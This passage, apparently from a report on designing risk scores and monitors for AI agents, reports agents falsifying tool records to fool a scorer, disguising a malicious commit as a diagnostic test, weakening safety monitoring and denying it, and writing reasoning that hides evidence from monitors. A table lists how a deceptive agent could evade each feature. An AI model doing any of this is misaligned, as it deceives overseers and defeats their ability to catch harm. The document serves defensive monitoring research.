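An earlier search for deception had missed the falsified tool records, and the investigators found some examples only while following up on its results. During their last two days on site, they added a search specifically for tampering, which led them to the 96 transcripts. Even that search missed some known cases, so the true share is probably above 7%.

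The investigators selected agents that had used the message board, where the falsification method spread, so 7% isn't an estimate for agents in general. If no other agents used the method, the share among all the agents launched was well below 1%.

Wijk and colleagues also state several limits:

- Their analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was itself one of the two models involved. It made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they can't rule out that it misled them.
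- A more skilful falsification might leave no trace in a transcript.
- The study covers events up to 13 July, but agents went on breaking into OpenAI's own systems after that.
- OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

### Fooling a scorer and fooling a person

Whenever the investigators saw agents reason about tampering with transcripts, the aim was to fool the automatic scorer. Agents also often reasoned about getting past automatic security checks. They rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. In one of the clearest exceptions, an agent submitted a malicious code change to Hugging Face with a title and description that made it look like a routine diagnostic test.

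This is only mildly reassuring. The agents expected a model to read their transcripts, so they had little reason to think about human readers. Risk scores are also assigned automatically, and an agent that wouldn't lie to a person might still arrange its work to get a low score. Overseers can't count on other agents to report such behavior. A search for agents that considered alerting a human found between three and six, and none of them alerted one.

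The conditions were unusual. Many tasks were impossible, the main model was a research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and OpenAI had turned off its filters against hacking for the test. But similar behaviour has occurred elsewhere. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model in limited internal use that deliberately got around a scanner through steps that each looked acceptable. The model told the user what it was doing. OpenAI concludes that a model working for a long time can learn the blind spots of an approval system.

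These cases show that agents adapt to inspection, at least when it keeps them from finishing a task. None of them shows an agent with a harmful aim of its own studying a risk ranking and choosing the least inspected action.

### Attacks on auto mode

Adversarial testing can show how a monitor handles deliberate attacks before an agent attempts any. For example, in a two-week trial of Claude Code's auto mode, Apollo Research inserted failures of varying severity into real coding sessions, used existing collections of test attacks, and ran dynamic tests in which the attack wasn't fixed in advance (*Red-teaming auto mode*, 2026).

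After Anthropic improved the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Most of the gain seems to carry over to new attacks. If the old classifier missed 12 of 100 attacks in the set Anthropic never had access to, the new one would catch about six of those 12 but miss about two of the 88 the old one caught. It would therefore miss about eight, close to the 7% for all attacks.

This tests whether the improvements work on attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen. An attacker who studied the new classifier might still find new gaps, so the 7% could rise again. Apollo plans to repeat such tests when developers release new versions of their monitors.

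The improvement came mainly from giving the classifier more facts about its surroundings. But Apollo Research warns that more information also raises costs, slows the monitor down and gives attackers more places to plant instructions.

### Danish taxpayers

The evidence on how people respond to inspection is much better, because researchers can assign audits at random. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues randomly chose half of a representative sample of over 40,000 Danish taxpayers for a thorough audit and deliberately left the other half unaudited. The next year, they sent letters threatening an audit to random members of both groups.

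Employers and banks report wages and interest to the tax authority, while some other income appears only on the taxpayer's own return. The audits found far more evasion in the second kind. The working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* puts the evasion rate at 0.3% for income that a third party reports and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reports. Third parties report about 95% of all income. Out of every 1,000 kroner of income, people therefore hide about 3 of the 950 that third parties report and about 18 of the other 50, so nearly nine tenths of the evasion is in 5% of the income.

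An auditor who ranked income by whether a third party had reported it would predict evasion very well, even though every taxpayer could guess the rule, because most employees can't turn their wages into income that nobody reports. However, evasion on wages is also low because the tax authority compares returns with employers' reports. If it stopped doing this because wages looked safe, evasion might rise. Similarly, defects in code changes could rise if a low risk score exempted them from review.

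The experiment also shows that people respond to the chance of inspection. Taxpayers who had been audited reported more income the following year, as did those who received a letter. Kleven and colleagues found a larger effect when the letter stated a higher probability of an audit. They suggest that an audit makes people think detection is more likely. An agent might learn that detection is less likely if a monitor repeatedly lets its harmful actions pass.

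### Indonesian road projects

Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) reports an experiment in over 600 Indonesian villages, each building a road with public money. The government normally audited about 4% of such projects. Olken chose some villages at random and had officials there told in advance that an audit was certain.

To measure theft without relying on the audits, independent engineers estimated what each finished road should have cost. The gap between their estimate and the official cost was the missing money. Making audits certain reduced the missing share of spending by about eight percentage points, from roughly 28%. Inviting more villagers to help monitor the projects had little effect on average.

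A drop of eight points is large, but about 20% of the money still went missing from projects whose officials knew an audit was coming. Full coverage can't deter much if the auditors miss the theft or nobody punishes it. Relatives of project officials also got more of the jobs on audited roads, which suggests that some officials switched to favours that auditors would find harder to object to. An overseer who reads every payment an agent makes should likewise watch for the agent doing harm through deletions and messages instead.

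People fear fines and disgrace, but an agent may not fear anything similar. The more useful lesson from these experiments is that inspectors benefit from evidence the inspected party didn't supply. Taxpayers rarely hide income that somebody else reports, and Olken could measure the theft because engineers examined the road instead of the village's accounts.

### Malicious commits without reading the code

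For code, a comparable approach scores changes by the circumstances in which they arrived. *Anomalicious* (Gonzalez, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that looks for unusual commits on GitHub by applying rules to commit logs and repository information, without reading the code itself.

In 15 repositories that attackers had infected with malware, the tool found 53.33% of the malicious commits. It flagged under 1% of all commits in most of the repositories. At those rates, a reviewer of a project with 1,000 commits, one of them malicious, would have at most ten flagged commits to check and a slightly better than even chance of finding the malicious one. Checking ten commits at random would give a 1% chance.

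The test is small. If each repository had one malicious commit, the result is 8 out of 15, and the true rate could plausibly be from 27% to 79%. The attackers also weren't trying to avoid this particular tool.

An attacker can also falsify parts of a commit log, because whoever makes the commit supplies the author's name, the date and the message. The hosting site separately records which account uploaded the change, and that record is much harder to fake.

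### Features the agent can't write

Risk features for agents differ in the same way. Some are records that the agent writes, and others come from systems outside its control:

| Feature | Where the record comes from | What a deceptive agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The agent | Write something harmless |
| Stated reasons | The agent | Leave out the real reason |
| Size | The agent decides how to divide its work | Split or pad a change |
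| Command results in the transcript | Software the agent may be able to reach | Falsify them |
| Permissions used | The system that grants access | Find a route that needs less sensitive ones |
| Network logs | A gateway outside the agent's environment | Use a destination that looks ordinary |
| Systems touched | The systems themselves | Do harm somewhere with a lower score |

The last three rows show that outside records stop an agent from lying about an action, but not from choosing a different action with a lower score. Random inspection is necessary to deal with such substitutions. Outside records still make evasion harder, because the agent has to find another way to do the harm instead of describing it differently.

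They also stay reliable only while the agent cannot interfere with them. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two agents doing routine work had weakened its safety monitoring, that one of them had denied it, and that other agents had launched work with monitoring turned off (Zorz, 2026, *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*).

Using only outside records would presumably make a risk score less accurate for honest mistakes. Nobody seems to have measured the loss directly, and the indirect evidence is mixed:

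- Prime Video's model predicted incidents equally well without any measure of a change's size.
- The auto mode classifier caught more overreach without the agent's explanations and command output.
- Luo and colleagues' reviewers would lose about a quarter of their findings if they had only the code, without questions drawn from the agent's transcript.

The last result is about close reading rather than ranking, but it suggests that an agent's own account helps most in finding mistakes the agent isn't trying to hide.

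Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how much of the harm is deliberate. Let $a$ be the recall lost on accidents and $g$ the recall gained on deliberate harm when a team drops the features that agents write. The change reduces total harm if the share of harm that is deliberate is above

$$\frac{a}{a+g}.$$

In a made-up example, a score that uses every feature catches 60% of accidents and 10% of deliberate harm, while a score based on outside records catches 50% and 30%. The second score catches 10 percentage points fewer accidents ($a$) and 20 points more deliberate harm ($g$), so it is better if more than a third of the harm is deliberate. For most current agents, the share is probably much lower.

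A team can use both sources by calculating a score from outside records and letting the agent's own words raise that score but never lower it. An agent that writes about cheating would then get more attention, and calling a malicious change a diagnostic test wouldn't reduce its score. This would cause more false alarms, because a good explanation for an unusual action would no longer lower the score. The team would also need to limit the time spent reviewing actions whose scores were raised this way, or an agent could fill the queue with alarming descriptions of harmless work.

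This rule would have worked well on the ExploitGym agents, which discussed their cheating freely in their reasoning. A search found no agents that manipulated their reasoning to fool the scorer. But the reasoning of later models may be less revealing. According to The Stack, OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra model often writes shorter reasoning that omits or weakens the evidence a monitor needs. A lack of suspicious reasoning should therefore never count in an agent's favour.

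Comparing the two kinds of record could also reveal falsified tool records, even when the transcript looks normal. If a transcript shows no network access but the gateway logged an upload, somebody should read that run whatever its score.

A team could measure the loss of accuracy on its own data by training one model on all features and another on outside records only, then comparing how much known harm each finds in the same reading time. This gives an estimate of $a$. To estimate $g$, testers would rewrite the descriptions and stated reasons of the harmful items and divide the changes differently, without altering what the changes do, and the team would score everything again. This second estimate applies to an agent that disguises its work, but not to one that finds a different way to do the harm.
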